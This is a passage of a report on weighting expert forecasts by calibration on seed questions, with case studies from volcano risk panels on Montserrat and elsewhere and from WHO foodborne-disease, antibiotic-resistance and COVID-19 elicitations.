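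The equally weighted linear pool did better than these individual results might suggest, with a calibration score above 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies. Overconfident experts tend to miss in different places, so a pool of their narrow distributions is wide enough to include the true value. In an extreme case, a later study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every seed question scored below 0.001, but the equally weighted panel scored 0.44.

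Performance weights therefore have less room to improve calibration than to narrow the panel's answer. They had a higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, typically by a factor of about 3.4. Using only the best expert also beat equal weights, by a factor of 1.8. But these figures overstate how well both approaches perform, because the studies used the same seed questions to identify the good experts and to test the result.

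Quantile averaging did much worse, because it can produce a narrow range that lies between the experts' answers and that none of them believes. Its distributions failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies, and at the 0.1% level in nine.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows that averaging experts' medians can also give a poor single estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in the United States in 2016. The average of their medians was 533, and the true number was 200. Pooling their full distributions gave a median close to 200 with either equal or performance weights. Across 570 such questions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.65 times the error from performance weights and 1.46 times the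 error from an equally weighted pool. Most of the improvement came from asking for full distributions and pooling them properly. Switching from equal to performance weights reduced the error by only about another 11%, and this was again measured on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

### Tests on questions that did not set the weights

Researchers can rarely check directly whether experts with high scores on the seeds also did better on the target questions, because the correct answers usually come too late. Instead, researchers use cross-validation, in which they calculate weights from some of the seeds and test them on the rest.

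Robert Clemen started this line of work in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He left out one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every way of dividing the seeds between setting the weights and testing them, to learn how the number of seeds affects the method. Colson and Cooke used only divisions in which 80% of the seeds set the weights. With ten seeds, eight set the weights and two test them, which gives 45 possible divisions. The results below overlap because some studies appear in more than one test.

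| Test | Comparisons | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, leaving out one seed at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Cooke, leaving out half the seeds | 26 | 20 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every division | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, leaving out a fifth | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, leaving out a fifth | 49 | 42 |

If the two kinds of weights were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins in 33 studies would be roughly 0.1%, and the chance of 42 or more in 49 would be about 1 in 5 million. The advantage is modest, though. In the 33 studies, the typical ratio of combined scores fell from 3.4 on the original seeds to 1.4 on the held-out ones.

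Performance weights also scored lower on calibration than equal weights on the held-out questions, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 across the 49 studies. (A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5.) They still performed better overall because their distributions were much more informative. Colson and Cooke consider the loss in calibration small, since calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what the forecast is for. A government that mainly wants to avoid being unprepared for a very short transition might prefer the wider distribution from equal weights, while one that has to choose between a two-year and a ten-year programme would get more use from a narrower one.

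The method's success depended mostly on whether the panel included a very good expert. The out-of-sample advantage had no clear relationship with the number of experts or seeds, but it did correlate with the best expert's calibration (rank correlation 0.5). If everyone on a panel is poorly calibrated, the method has no well-calibrated expert to give the weight to. In one study on Spain from the 2022 update of the database, calibration was below 0.0001 with either kind of weights.

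### The dispute over Clemen's test

Clemen's result of 9 wins in 14 studies is weak evidence for performance weights, since chance alone would produce at least that many wins about a fifth of the time. Lin and Cheng later applied his approach to more studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference across 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the panel's probability of heads is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the expert who said 80% has the better score on the remaining tosses and gets four times the other's weight. The panel's probability of tails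 drops to 32%, and the panel must then predict the tail that was removed. Likewise, when a head is removed, the panel's probability of heads drops to 32%. Over ten tosses, the panel's score is about a hundred times worse than it would have been with the original weights.

The bias is real, but the example also shows how sensitive the weights are to a single answer, which is a weakness. In the joint US-European study of how plumes spread, the leading expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which one of the 23 seeds was removed. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of leaving out three. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Cross-validation therefore supports weighting by performance in general much better than it supports any particular set of weights.

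Some of the conflicting results may come from software errors. Cooke could not match six of the 28 studies in Lin and Cheng's first paper to any in the database, and many of the paper's scores for the other 22 differed from the published ones. Colson and Cooke also found minor errors in Eggstaff's program and corrected them before using it.

### Which score should decide?

Most of these tests judge performance weights by the same product of calibration and information that the method uses to set them. Eggstaff and colleagues used an independent measure, which was whose median was closer to the truth. Performance weights had the closer median in 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions, but the predictions overlap so heavily that this is much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

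Forecasting tournaments typically score each answer separately, for example with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Cooke objects to adding up such scores to judge experts. He imagines two forecasters who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, with 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days in every group. For the second, it never rains on days given a probability below 50% and always rains on the others. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets a better quadratic score, 0.835 against 0.665.

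Cooke takes this as a reason to reject the score. One could also conclude that the second forecaster is more useful, because anybody who knew their record could predict the weather perfectly. The classical model uses experts' probabilities as stated, so calibration matters much more than it would if organisers used the experts' records to correct them first.

### Are ten seeds enough?

The usual number of seeds is ten, which Cooke describes as a compromise between the quality of the test and the burden on the experts. The test is crude with so few seeds, because the expected number of true values in each outer bin is only 0.5, and a common rule of thumb for such tests is that it should be at least five.

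His 2013 simulations show how often this leads to mistakes. The overconfident expert whose 90% ranges catch only 60% of true values fails the 5% calibration test 36% of the time with five seeds and 54% of the time with ten. A perfectly calibrated colleague would score lower than this expert 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% with ten. Cooke responds that the differences in real panels are usually large enough for even a crude test to detect. This is convincing for experts like Cleo, but not for close calls between people like Ada and Ben.

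Bolger and Rowe go further in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) and question whether weighting experts does any good. One reason for doubt is that a person can judge their own uncertainty well on seed questions and still have no special insight into the target question. Another is that apparent differences between experts may just be noise from tiredness, distraction or the choice of seeds. Hanea, McBride and colleagues also describe continuing disagreement over how best to combine experts' answers in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*.

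Cooke and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the differences between experts are only noise, which they call the random expert hypothesis. For each seed question, they shuffled the answers randomly among the panel members, so that each "scrambled expert" had answers from several real ones. If the hypothesis is right, real panels should look like scrambled ones, but if some people are consistently good, scrambling should spread their good answers around and leave fewer high scores.

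They scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. Under the random expert hypothesis, the real panel's average calibration should exceed the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, found that adding the 25th and 75th percentiles made no difference to such tests. In about a fifth of the studies, the experts may still have been equally good or equally bad, and organisers cannot know beforehand whether this will be true of their own panel.

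This is strong evidence that experts differ consistently within a set of seeds. Cooke and colleagues also treat it as evidence against equal weights, which ignore such differences. But two experts can differ in skill even if ten questions are too few to measure the difference usefully. The test also cannot show that skill on the seeds carries over to a very different target question, and a question about a transition nobody has seen is extremely different from the seeds.

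### Seeds that share a cause

The chi-square calculation assumes that the seeds are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines what happens when they are not. In the study of political violence, eight of the seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge would have pushed many of the true values above the experts' 95th percentiles. The formula would then have counted an expert's single failure to foresee the surge as up to eight separate mistakes.

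In Calleo's simulations with strongly related seeds, 14% of perfectly calibrated experts failed the 5% test with ten seeds. With 100 seeds, 68% failed, because each extra seed added more apparent evidence than real evidence. If every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even thousands of seeds provide no more evidence than about 15 independent ones.

Calleo's simplest correction replaces *N* in the formula with an effective number of seeds. In the main estimates for three studies, 21 seeds on political violence were worth about 11 independent ones, 18 on terrorism about 13, and 20 on oil and economic growth about 11. These estimates depend heavily on how the links between questions are modeled. Across 45 published studies, 75% of experts fail the ordinary 5% test. If the seeds in every study were worth only half their number, 53% would still fail. Dependence could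 therefore explain some of the experts' poor record, but probably not most of it.

The correction also changes the weights. If the ten seeds in the worked example counted as only five, the calibration scores would be 0.93 for Ada, 0.62 for Ben and 0.014 for Cleo. With no cutoff, Ben's weight would rise from 38% to 51%, overtaking Ada's, and Cleo's would rise to about 2%. The panel's answer would still be about 14%, because the effects of Ada's lower weight and Cleo's higher weight nearly cancel out.

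Random scrambling may be vulnerable to the same problem. An expert who misjudges one cause shared by several seeds will do badly on all of them, which will look like a lasting lack of skill. Scrambling would spread these errors among the panel's experts, so the real panel would differ from the scrambled ones even if the expert had only been unlucky once.

Calleo also compared the simulated panels' forecasts on new questions with and without a cutoff, using a standard score for percentiles instead of the classical model's own. Performance weights reduced the error by 13–19% relative to equal weights when there was no cutoff, but gained little or nothing with the optimised cutoff. This favours keeping everyone in the panel and letting the weights reduce the influence of those with poor scores, though organisers would then give up Cooke's long-run guarantee of honesty. The correction for dependence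 did not improve the forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse. It is more useful for deciding whether an expert has really failed than for improving the combined forecast.

Researchers have also started to apply the method to AI systems. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses seed questions to weight the answers of several language models. Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not the best on every measure. Their advantage was clearer when some of the models were unreliable, which fits the evidence from human panels that the method is best at identifying very poor performers.

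### Shortcuts that don't work

Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found in *Calibration and information in expert resolution* (1988) that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions from an almanac did not predict their performance on questions in their field. Experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well on the almanac questions, but the experienced experts did much better on the questions in their field. This suggests that organisers can't use almanac questions to avoid the work of preparing good seed questions.

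Reputation is not a good substitute either. Weights based on how often other researchers cite an expert have performed about as well as equal weights. In a few studies, experts' ratings of each other correlated negatively with measured performance. This is a good reason not to let a panel set its own weights, though it is too little evidence to conclude that experts generally prefer their worse-calibrated colleagues.

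## Volcanology: expert panels on Montserrat and elsewhere

Good scores on seed questions are useful only if they predict accuracy on the target questions, and most panels never find out whether they do. The panel for the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a small British territory in the Caribbean, is an exception. It has met regularly since 1997, usually to forecast the next six or twelve months, so the outcomes of many of its target questions are now known.

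A crisis in 1976 had taught volcanologists that they needed a better way to give advice. The authorities on the nearby French island of Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for several months, fearing a repeat of the 1902 eruption that killed as many as 29,000 people on Martinique, but no such eruption came. Willy Aspinall recalls in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2006) that the scientists quarrelled in public and that volcanology lost much of its credibility. In 1994, he and Gordon Woo suggested using Cooke's classical model in the next crisis.

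The Montserrat crisis began in July 1995, when Soufrière Hills became active after about 400 quiet years. The volcano takes up a third of the island, which then had about 12,000 inhabitants. The main danger was pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot ash, gas and rock that run down the valleys when part of the lava dome collapses. In June 1997, one of these flows killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone.

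### The panel and its seed questions

The scientists held their first elicitations within weeks of the first explosions. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) describes a later round with ten of its own staff and five scientists in Britain. The observatory called the method experimental and regarded the results as only part of the information its chief scientist would use to advise the authorities.

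A Risk Assessment Panel of observatory staff and outside experts took over the longer-term forecasts in December 1997, and a Scientific Advisory Committee replaced it in 2003. The scientists met about every six months, according to *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009). They now meet once a year, with funding from the UK Foreign Office.

The organisers wrote the seed questions hurriedly in the first weeks of the crisis, to identify people with good judgment about volcanic hazards, as distinct from scholarship. One question asked what percentage of deaths worldwide pyroclastic flows had caused, and another asked what a well-known evacuation had cost. Nearly all of the more than 70 scientists and technicians who worked at the observatory over the following decade answered the same set. These questions are in the right field but quite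 far from the target questions. Somebody could know the death toll from past flows and still have little idea whether this dome would collapse to the north.

The standard formula gave the top expert 48,000 times the weight of the bottom one. The ratio fell to 174 when the analysts calculated the weights as if there were half as many seed questions, and to 27 when they used a third. Calleo later proposed the same kind of adjustment to correct for seed questions that share a cause. On Montserrat, the motive was partly diplomatic, because Aspinall found that people who commission an elicitation often accept smaller ratios more readily. In a study of British dams, he and the study's owners agreed that no expert should have more than 100 times the weight of another.

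This concession widened the panel's combined distribution, because people with poor scores and extreme answers kept more influence. Aspinall thought this was useful because it showed the full extent of scientific uncertainty in the group. He also valued the procedure for giving a say to technicians and junior scientists, some of whom knew the volcano better than the visiting professors but would probably have been ignored in a traditional hierarchy. The experts gave their answers semi-confidentially, so they could say what they believed without having to defend it to politicians or the press.

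### From an event tree to a risk of death

The question "Is the volcano dangerous?" is too vague for an expert to answer with a probability, so the scientists drew an event tree. Each branch of this diagram is one possible next step and has a probability that depends on the steps before it. An early tree for Soufrière Hills started with unrest and then branched on whether magma was involved. If it was, the volcano might first produce a dome or an explosion. A dome might then stop growing, keep growing or collapse. A collapse might send flows only down the Tar River valley to the east, or also to the north and west, where they could reach more people.

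The panel discussed the latest measurements before each round, then its members answered individually. If the answers were far apart, the organisers could reopen the discussion to check whether someone had misunderstood the question, and then ask again. The probability on each branch was a weighted average of the answers. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose the panel gives a 20% chance that the dome will start growing towards a village within six months, and a 10% chance that a large collapse will follow if it does, so the chance of both is 2%. If a flow kills 90% of the people it reaches, a resident who stays at home has a 1.8% risk of death over the six months.

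The real calculations used a distribution for each quantity. A computer drew a value from every distribution, calculated the number of deaths, and repeated this thousands of times. Where the scientists had a physical model, such as one for how far a flow of a given volume would travel, they used it, and used expert judgment only for the inputs they could not measure.

*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes the several forms in which officials received the results. One graph showed the probability of at least a given number of deaths. Another placed a resident's yearly risk of being killed by the volcano on a ladder next to everyday and occupational risks, and the authorities particularly liked this one. The committee also reported whether the overall risk had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

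### The evacuation of the Belham Valley

In 2002, the dome kept growing, and a large collapse to the northwest could have sent flows into the populated lower Belham Valley. According to Sparks and Aspinall, the panel's chair and its specialist in risk assessment, the panel concluded that a collapse of 3 million cubic metres would probably reach the lower valley and that one of 10 million would reach the sea. The panel used elicitation for questions it could not answer with the models, such as which way the dome would grow and how the clouds of hot ash above a flow would behave. It also had to allow for outcomes that would remove the threat, including the end of the eruption or a large collapse in another direction.

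The calculations showed that evacuating the valley would cut the risk of mass casualties on the island by a factor of ten, to below the risk from hurricanes. The authorities evacuated it in October 2002. On 12 July 2003, a huge part of the dome collapsed to the east, away from the valley, and residents returned in August. The panel had considered a collapse to the east as one of the possible outcomes, so the direction of the collapse doesn't show that the evacuation was unnecessary.

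Decisions are also less closely tied to forecasts than this case suggests. Sparks and Aspinall attribute the evacuation to scientific advice, but Aspinall and Wadge say that few if any changes to the zone boundaries can be traced to specific advice from the committee. The observatory advises the authorities from day to day, and officials did not formally explain their decisions to the committee. Most of those decisions were still consistent with the risks the scientists had calculated. Several later flows travelled so far that they could easily have hurt or killed people if officials had not restricted access, and as of 2014 the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

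### Comparing the forecasts with events

Geoffrey Wadge and Aspinall reviewed the assessments from 1997 to 2011 in a 2014 paper. In their 2015 summary, they report comparing 110 of the scientists' probabilities with what happened. Of these, 75 concerned events that could kill people, and 83% of those 75 were more accurate than an "uninformed" baseline forecast. No hazard surprised the scientists or exceeded the range of sizes in their scenarios.

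Unlike cross-validation, the Montserrat check used the target questions themselves, which the experts had answered before anyone knew the outcome and while people's lives depended on the advice. Few other volcanoes have such a record. Woo (2017) observes in *Stochastic Modelling of Past Volcanic Crises* that once a crisis fades, people lose interest in how likely an eruption had been.

The 83% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it depends heavily on the baseline. The measure was the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the forecast's Brier score divided by the baseline's. Suppose the panel gives a dangerous event a 10% chance and it does not happen. The panel's Brier score is then 0.01. A baseline of 50% would score 0.25, giving the panel an excellent skill score of 0.96, but a baseline of 5% would score 0.0025, giving the panel a skill score of −3. Against the 50% baseline,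 anyone who always says "10%" looks skilful as long as most dangerous events do not happen.

Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation Case Histories*, explains that weather forecasters can take their baseline from the long-run frequency of an event. A volcano that had been quiet for 400 years had no comparable record. The 75 forecasts are not independent, because they all concern one volcano and many cover similar events in successive rounds. The reviewers had worked on the assessments they were reviewing.

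The published result also doesn't compare performance weights with equal weights. It is evidence that a weighted panel with regular meetings and good monitoring gave useful forecasts, but equal weights might have done just as well. Someone would have to recalculate the old forecasts with equal weights and score both versions against the same events to find out.

An earlier review found that, by March 1997, the scenarios judged most likely had proved fairly accurate, and flows to the east had been the main hazard, as expected. The scientists had put the chance of a significant explosive eruption at 10%, but they did not recognise the build-up to the one that occurred on 17 September 1996.

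### Events without a precedent

Frequent forecasts are a much weaker test of probabilities for very rare events. In December 1997, the scientists considered an explosive eruption 250 times the size of the largest so far. Nothing like it had ever happened on Montserrat. The world's 1,500 or so volcanoes together produce one such eruption every 25 years, or 1 in 37,500 per volcano per year. But that average was a poor guide to Soufrière Hills, which was already erupting. Many of the experts thought the system was too small, and its magma the wrong kind, for an eruption of that size. They still didn't call it impossible, because any volcano's first very large eruption has no precedent at that volcano and they knew their understanding was limited.

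No such event occurred in the 14 years that the review covers, but this barely tests the estimate. Even if the true probability had been 5% a year, the chance of 14 years without one would have been 49%. An estimate of 0.1% a year could therefore have been fifty times too low and still had about an even chance of appearing correct. Forecasts of a very fast transition to superhuman AI are similarly hard to test, because a good record on frequent, moderate events would be little evidence of their accuracy.

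### How long would the eruption last?

The authorities also asked how long the eruption would last, because the island's development depended on it. Of the questions asked on Montserrat, this one most resembles how long the AI transition will take, and the scientists were much less comfortable with it. In March 1997, the 15 experts gave a mean of 2.4 more years, which would have made the eruption about four years long in total. The upper end of their range was about 50 years. The observatory wrote that there was "no rational basis" for predicting the length and warned readers not to take the mean literally.

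Wadge, Voight and colleagues, in *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, give the dates when lava was reaching the surface.

| Lava phase | Approximate length | Pause that followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1995 – March 1998 | 28 months | 20 months |
| November 1999 – July 2003 | 44 months | 25 months |
| August 2005 – April 2007 | 20 months | 15 months |
| July 2008 – January 2009 | 6 months | 9 months |
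| October 2009 – February 2010 | 4 months | More than 15 years so far |

The experts' mean estimate was that the eruption would end in August 1999. Lava stopped flowing 17 months before that date and started again three months after it. Measured from March 1997, the eruption lasted another year if the first pause counts as the end, and almost 13 years if the last lava does. Wadge and colleagues still describe the eruption as continuing. All three answers lie within the experts' range, mostly because the range was so wide.

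Statistical forecasts had the same problem. Sparks and Aspinall fitted a curve to the durations of 137 similar eruptions. Most had ended within five years, but the 15 that had not tended to last much longer. For an eruption that had already lasted 94 months, the curve gave a 3% chance that it would end within six months and a 50% chance that it would last at least 20 years in total. Counting from the first explosions, Soufrière Hills reached 94 months in about May 2003. The lava stopped in July and did not return for two years. Whether the eruption had ended, the outcome given a 3% chance, or had only paused depended on how the end of an eruption was defined, and nobody had needed a definition until then.

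### Campi Flegrei: setting the rules in advance

Several hundred thousand people live inside Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic crater next to Naples. Volcanologists have used elicitation to interpret evidence about where and when it might erupt.

In *Quantifying volcanic hazard at Campi Flegrei caldera (Italy) with uncertainty assessment*, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2015) mapped where a new vent might open. They already had maps of past vents, faults and fractures, so they asked the experts how much weight to give each kind of evidence. The seed questions were about Campi Flegrei, other Italian volcanoes and explosive volcanism in general. Past vents were the most informative. In part of the central-eastern area, the probability of a new vent per square kilometre was about six times the baseline for the whole crater.

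In a separate project, about 30 experts spent five years agreeing on which monitoring measurements would count as abnormal and how much each should raise the probability of an eruption. They did this while the volcano was quiet, so that other scientists could examine the rules and nobody would have to invent them in an emergency.

Crescentini and Galluzzo (2025), in *Forecasting the evolution of the current unrest of Campi Flegrei*, applied the rules from a 2015 elicitation to recent measurements. The probability that magma was moving at shallow depth was not negligible, but the monthly probability of an eruption stayed roughly constant throughout. This could mean that the danger has not changed, or that the experts of 2015 did not foresee which signs would matter. Fixing rules in advance protects a forecast from panic, but someone has to revise them when the evidence changes. Ferrara, Marzocchi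 and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the evolution of volcanic unrest*, set out to recalibrate the model with newly elicited values and evidence from the last few years.

### Santorini: one scientist and a few hours

In January 2011, earthquakes increased and the ground began to swell on the Greek island of Santorini. A year later, the British government wanted to know whether it should prepare to evacuate British citizens. There was no time for an expert panel, so the government's advisers built a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects used to update probabilities as evidence comes in.

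The network started with the chance of a lava flow or dome in a normal year, about 1.4%. If four signs were all present (earthquakes from breaking rock, tremors from moving fluid, swelling ground and volcanic gas), the probability rose to 77%. The odds therefore rose by a factor of about 230, which depends almost entirely on how likely each sign would be with and without rising magma. One scientist chose those likelihoods in a few hours. The advisers presented them as provisional and would have consulted more experts if the crisis had grown, but the unrest died down in early 2012.

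### Difficulties that volcanologists report

Time pressure was also a problem on Montserrat, where it led to hastily written seed questions. A structured elicitation also needs a trained facilitator, and Aspinall notes that one is hard to find during a crisis. Many volcanologists were unfamiliar with subjective probability and reluctant to try it in an emergency.

Few people are experts on any one volcano, but an online panel can draw on people far away. *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (2022) describes an April 2021 rehearsal of an imaginary crisis at Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the French island of La Réunion. Twenty-eight experts from nine countries took part remotely, and the organisers found the format workable despite several difficulties.

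The earthquakes on Santorini might have come from ordinary movements of the Earth's crust, and a strong earthquake could have killed hundreds of people, many more than the likely eruption. The advisers warned that volcanologists in a crisis can easily overlook such a possibility because they concentrate on their own specialism. Adding more volcanologists would therefore not necessarily have helped, and seed questions about volcanoes would not reveal the problem. A panel made up entirely of machine-learning researchers could have a similar blind spot if the length of the transition to superhuman AI depended on power stations or chip factories.

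Officials and the public often want a simpler answer than the experts can give. Aspinall left the uncertainty ranges off the event trees shown to the public because they made the trees too complicated to help general understanding. The committee's short statements are simpler still. In December 2023, it wrote that the chance of explosions or pyroclastic flows within a year "remains low" (COMET, *Montserrat Volcano Observatory*). It used the same words a year later (Discover Montserrat, *Soufrière Hills Volcano Remains Low, Says Preliminary SAC 29 Report*, 2024). Readers cannot tell from the two statements whether "low" meant 1% or 10%, or whether the estimate had changed.

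Even when officials have a precise estimate, such as a 1-in-1,000 chance that a resident will die, they must still decide whether the risk is too high. Aspinall and Wadge point out that there is no agreed level of tolerable volcanic risk on Montserrat or anywhere else.

A combined probability can also hide how much the experts disagree. *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece* (2025), an elicitation about a group of volcanoes near Santorini, introduces a "conformity score" that ranks the questions by how closely the experts' answers match. Officials can use it to see which estimates have broad support and where there may be major gaps in knowledge. Experts can agree because they share the same training, so the score is more useful for deciding where more research is needed than for judging which answers are right.

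## Epidemiology: foodborne disease, drug resistance and COVID-19

Epidemics can grow exponentially, and people can change their course by reacting to them. The transition to superhuman AI may share both of these properties, which volcanoes lack. Epidemiologists have also tested expert scoring on a large scale, in a World Health Organization (WHO) study of foodborne disease.

### The WHO study of foodborne disease

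Many of the microbes that people catch from food also spread through water, soil, animals or other people. To work out how much illness food causes, WHO needed to know food's share of cases for each microbe in each part of the world. Most countries lacked this data, so WHO commissioned an expert elicitation in 2013 and 2014. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes the elicitation, which covered 18 microbes and parasites, plus lead, in 14 subregions.

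The organisers approached 299 people, of whom 100 enrolled and 72 gave usable answers. The work was unpaid, and most of those who dropped out said they lacked time. The organisers considered more than publications when choosing experts, because relying on publications alone would have excluded many field workers in developing countries. Most experts could answer for several hazards or subregions, so the 72 people formed 134 overlapping panels.

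Each expert answered at least ten seed questions without looking anything up. Most of the answers came from public statistics and published research. One question asked for Americans' average blood lead level in a 2007–2008 survey, and another asked how much water and hygiene programmes had reduced diarrhoea, according to a 2005 review. For the target questions, experts had four weeks and could consult any source. An expert with a poor memory for statistics but good research habits could therefore have scored badly on the seeds and still given good estimates on the targets.

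Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* that only 4 of the 72 experts (6%) had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with 29% in earlier studies. They blame the constraints of a large project in which nobody met face to face and both the experts and the interviewers were new to the method. The experts with the narrowest ranges tended to be the worst calibrated (rank correlation −0.40), so weighting experts by their confidence would have given more weight to those who were worse calibrated.

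Equal weights gave acceptable calibration but very wide distributions. The average information score fell from 1.56 for individual experts to about 0.5 for the equally weighted panels. Performance weights raised it to 1.14, roughly the gain from halving every range. Calibration was somewhat lower than with equal weights, but only the panel on lead fell slightly below 0.05.

Aspinall and colleagues counted performance weights as having the higher combined score in 69% of the 112 distinct panels, while Hald and colleagues put the share at 62%. Both figures are well below the 97% in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, and all three were calculated on the same seed questions that set the weights. The panels overlapped too much for proper cross-validation, so the advantage on new questions might have been very small or absent.

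The final estimates were often very uncertain. In the subregion that includes the United States, the experts put food's share of cholera cases at 30%, with a 95% range of 1% to 95%. An earlier US study put the share at 100%, though it counted only infections caught within the country and did not cover other routes. Hald and colleagues found no studies that measured all the routes, so they could not check the estimates directly.

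### What changed when WHO repeated the study

WHO ran a second elicitation between 2023 and 2025 with 146 experts, covering 29 hazards and 17 subregions. Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues (2026), in *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways*, report that the share of disease attributed to food rose in 148 combinations of hazard and subregion and fell in 120. They think this probably reflects changes such as better sanitation, different farming practices and improved diagnosis. But the panel had also changed, and its members had received summaries of published research beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference reflects real changes in how the diseases spread or are diagnosed. Organisers tracking changes in AI forecasts would have the same problem unless some experts took part in every round.

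Specialist task forces reviewed the new results before WHO accepted them. For *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that cats spread, the experts' estimates were inconsistent with its life cycle, so WHO went back to values from the first study. For a tapeworm, WHO used a systematic review instead of the experts' estimates. The seed scores had not prevented these errors. Review by a task force can catch impossible answers, but it also gives the reviewers much of the discretion that an integrator has in an earthquake hazard study.

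*WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden* (2026) uses the experts' estimates of food's share of cases to calculate how much diarrhoeal disease comes from food. WHO used a global panel for *Shigella* bacteria in three subregions because too few local experts had answered.

### Forecasts of antibiotic resistance

Drug companies take many years to develop an antibiotic, so they and their funders need to know which bacteria will be resistant a decade later. For *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* (2019), Colson, Megiddo and colleagues interviewed experts in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in autumn 2016, who forecast resistance rates for 2018, 2021 and 2026. The ten seed questions came from the same kind of European surveillance data as the target questions, so they were much closer to the targets than the WHO study's seeds were.

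Only one expert in France, one in Italy and two in the United Kingdom had calibration scores above 0.05. Nobody in Spain did, and the Spanish panel scored badly under both equal and performance weights. In both France and Italy, performance weighting gave a single expert all the weight. Still, the medians under the two weightings differed by less than five percentage points in three-quarters of cases.

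Weights can matter more in a small panel. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* (2024), nine participants estimated patients' risk of dying within 30 days. Only two participants, both surgical residents, had calibration above 0.05, and they received 93% of the weight. Estimates across cases ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with performance weights.

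Colson and colleagues also fitted standard statistical models to the surveillance data and compared their forecasts with the experts'. The models' forecasts differed most for resistance to carbapenems, a class of last-resort antibiotics, in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which causes serious hospital infections. In Italy, the share of resistant samples had jumped from 1.3% in 2009 to 26.7% in 2011. A model that continued the trend put the 2026 rate between 98.7% and 99.9%. A model with no trend gave a 90% range of 1% to 99%. The experts thought the jump had alarmed hospitals into improving infection control, so the rate would probably level off or fall, though they allowed for further increases.

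For *E. coli* and carbapenems in the United Kingdom, the experts expected more resistance than the models did. The resistance rate had never reached 1%, and every model's 90% range stayed below 1%. The experts knew that doctors were prescribing more carbapenems, and their weighted forecast gave at least an even chance that the rate would exceed 1% in 2026.

Both arguments are sensible, but Colson and colleagues left scoring the forecasts against the actual rates to future work. Their study shows that experts can use information the models lack, but not that this made them more accurate. An older projection suggests why such information matters. It used data from 2001 to 2007 to forecast 2013 rates of *E. coli* resistance to another class of antibiotics, and assumed that each country's antibiotic use would stay constant. The actual rate was lower than projected in 17 of 18 European countries,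 and below the 95% range in 11.

### Weekly forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States

Experts forecasting COVID-19 faced a process that was growing much faster, and most of the outcomes were known within months. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed specialists in modelling infectious disease every week from mid-February to mid-May 2020. In total 41 took part, with 15 to 22 answering each week. The organisers combined the answers in an equally weighted linear pool and sent the results to state and federal health agencies.

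Every week, the experts forecast how many confirmed cases the country would have by that Sunday. In the first four surveys, the pool's median was on average 51% too low. In the next nine, the average error was only 2.5%, although errors in opposite directions could partly cancel out. In March, the experts began to receive feedback on their earlier forecasts, which may have helped. The epidemic's growth also slowed in April, which made the task easier.

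The pool's 90% ranges contained the true number in all 13 weeks. McAndrew and Reich suggest the ranges may have been too wide, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the same result about a quarter of the time. Narrower ranges did less well. The 80% range for 22 March ran from about 7,000 to 24,000 cases, and the true number was about 33,000. If the 80% and 90% ranges came from the same distribution, the true number was between its 90th and 95th percentiles. The 80% range for 29 March, from the same survey, ended at 81,500. The true number was about 139,000, which was higher than 15 of the 18 experts had considered possible.

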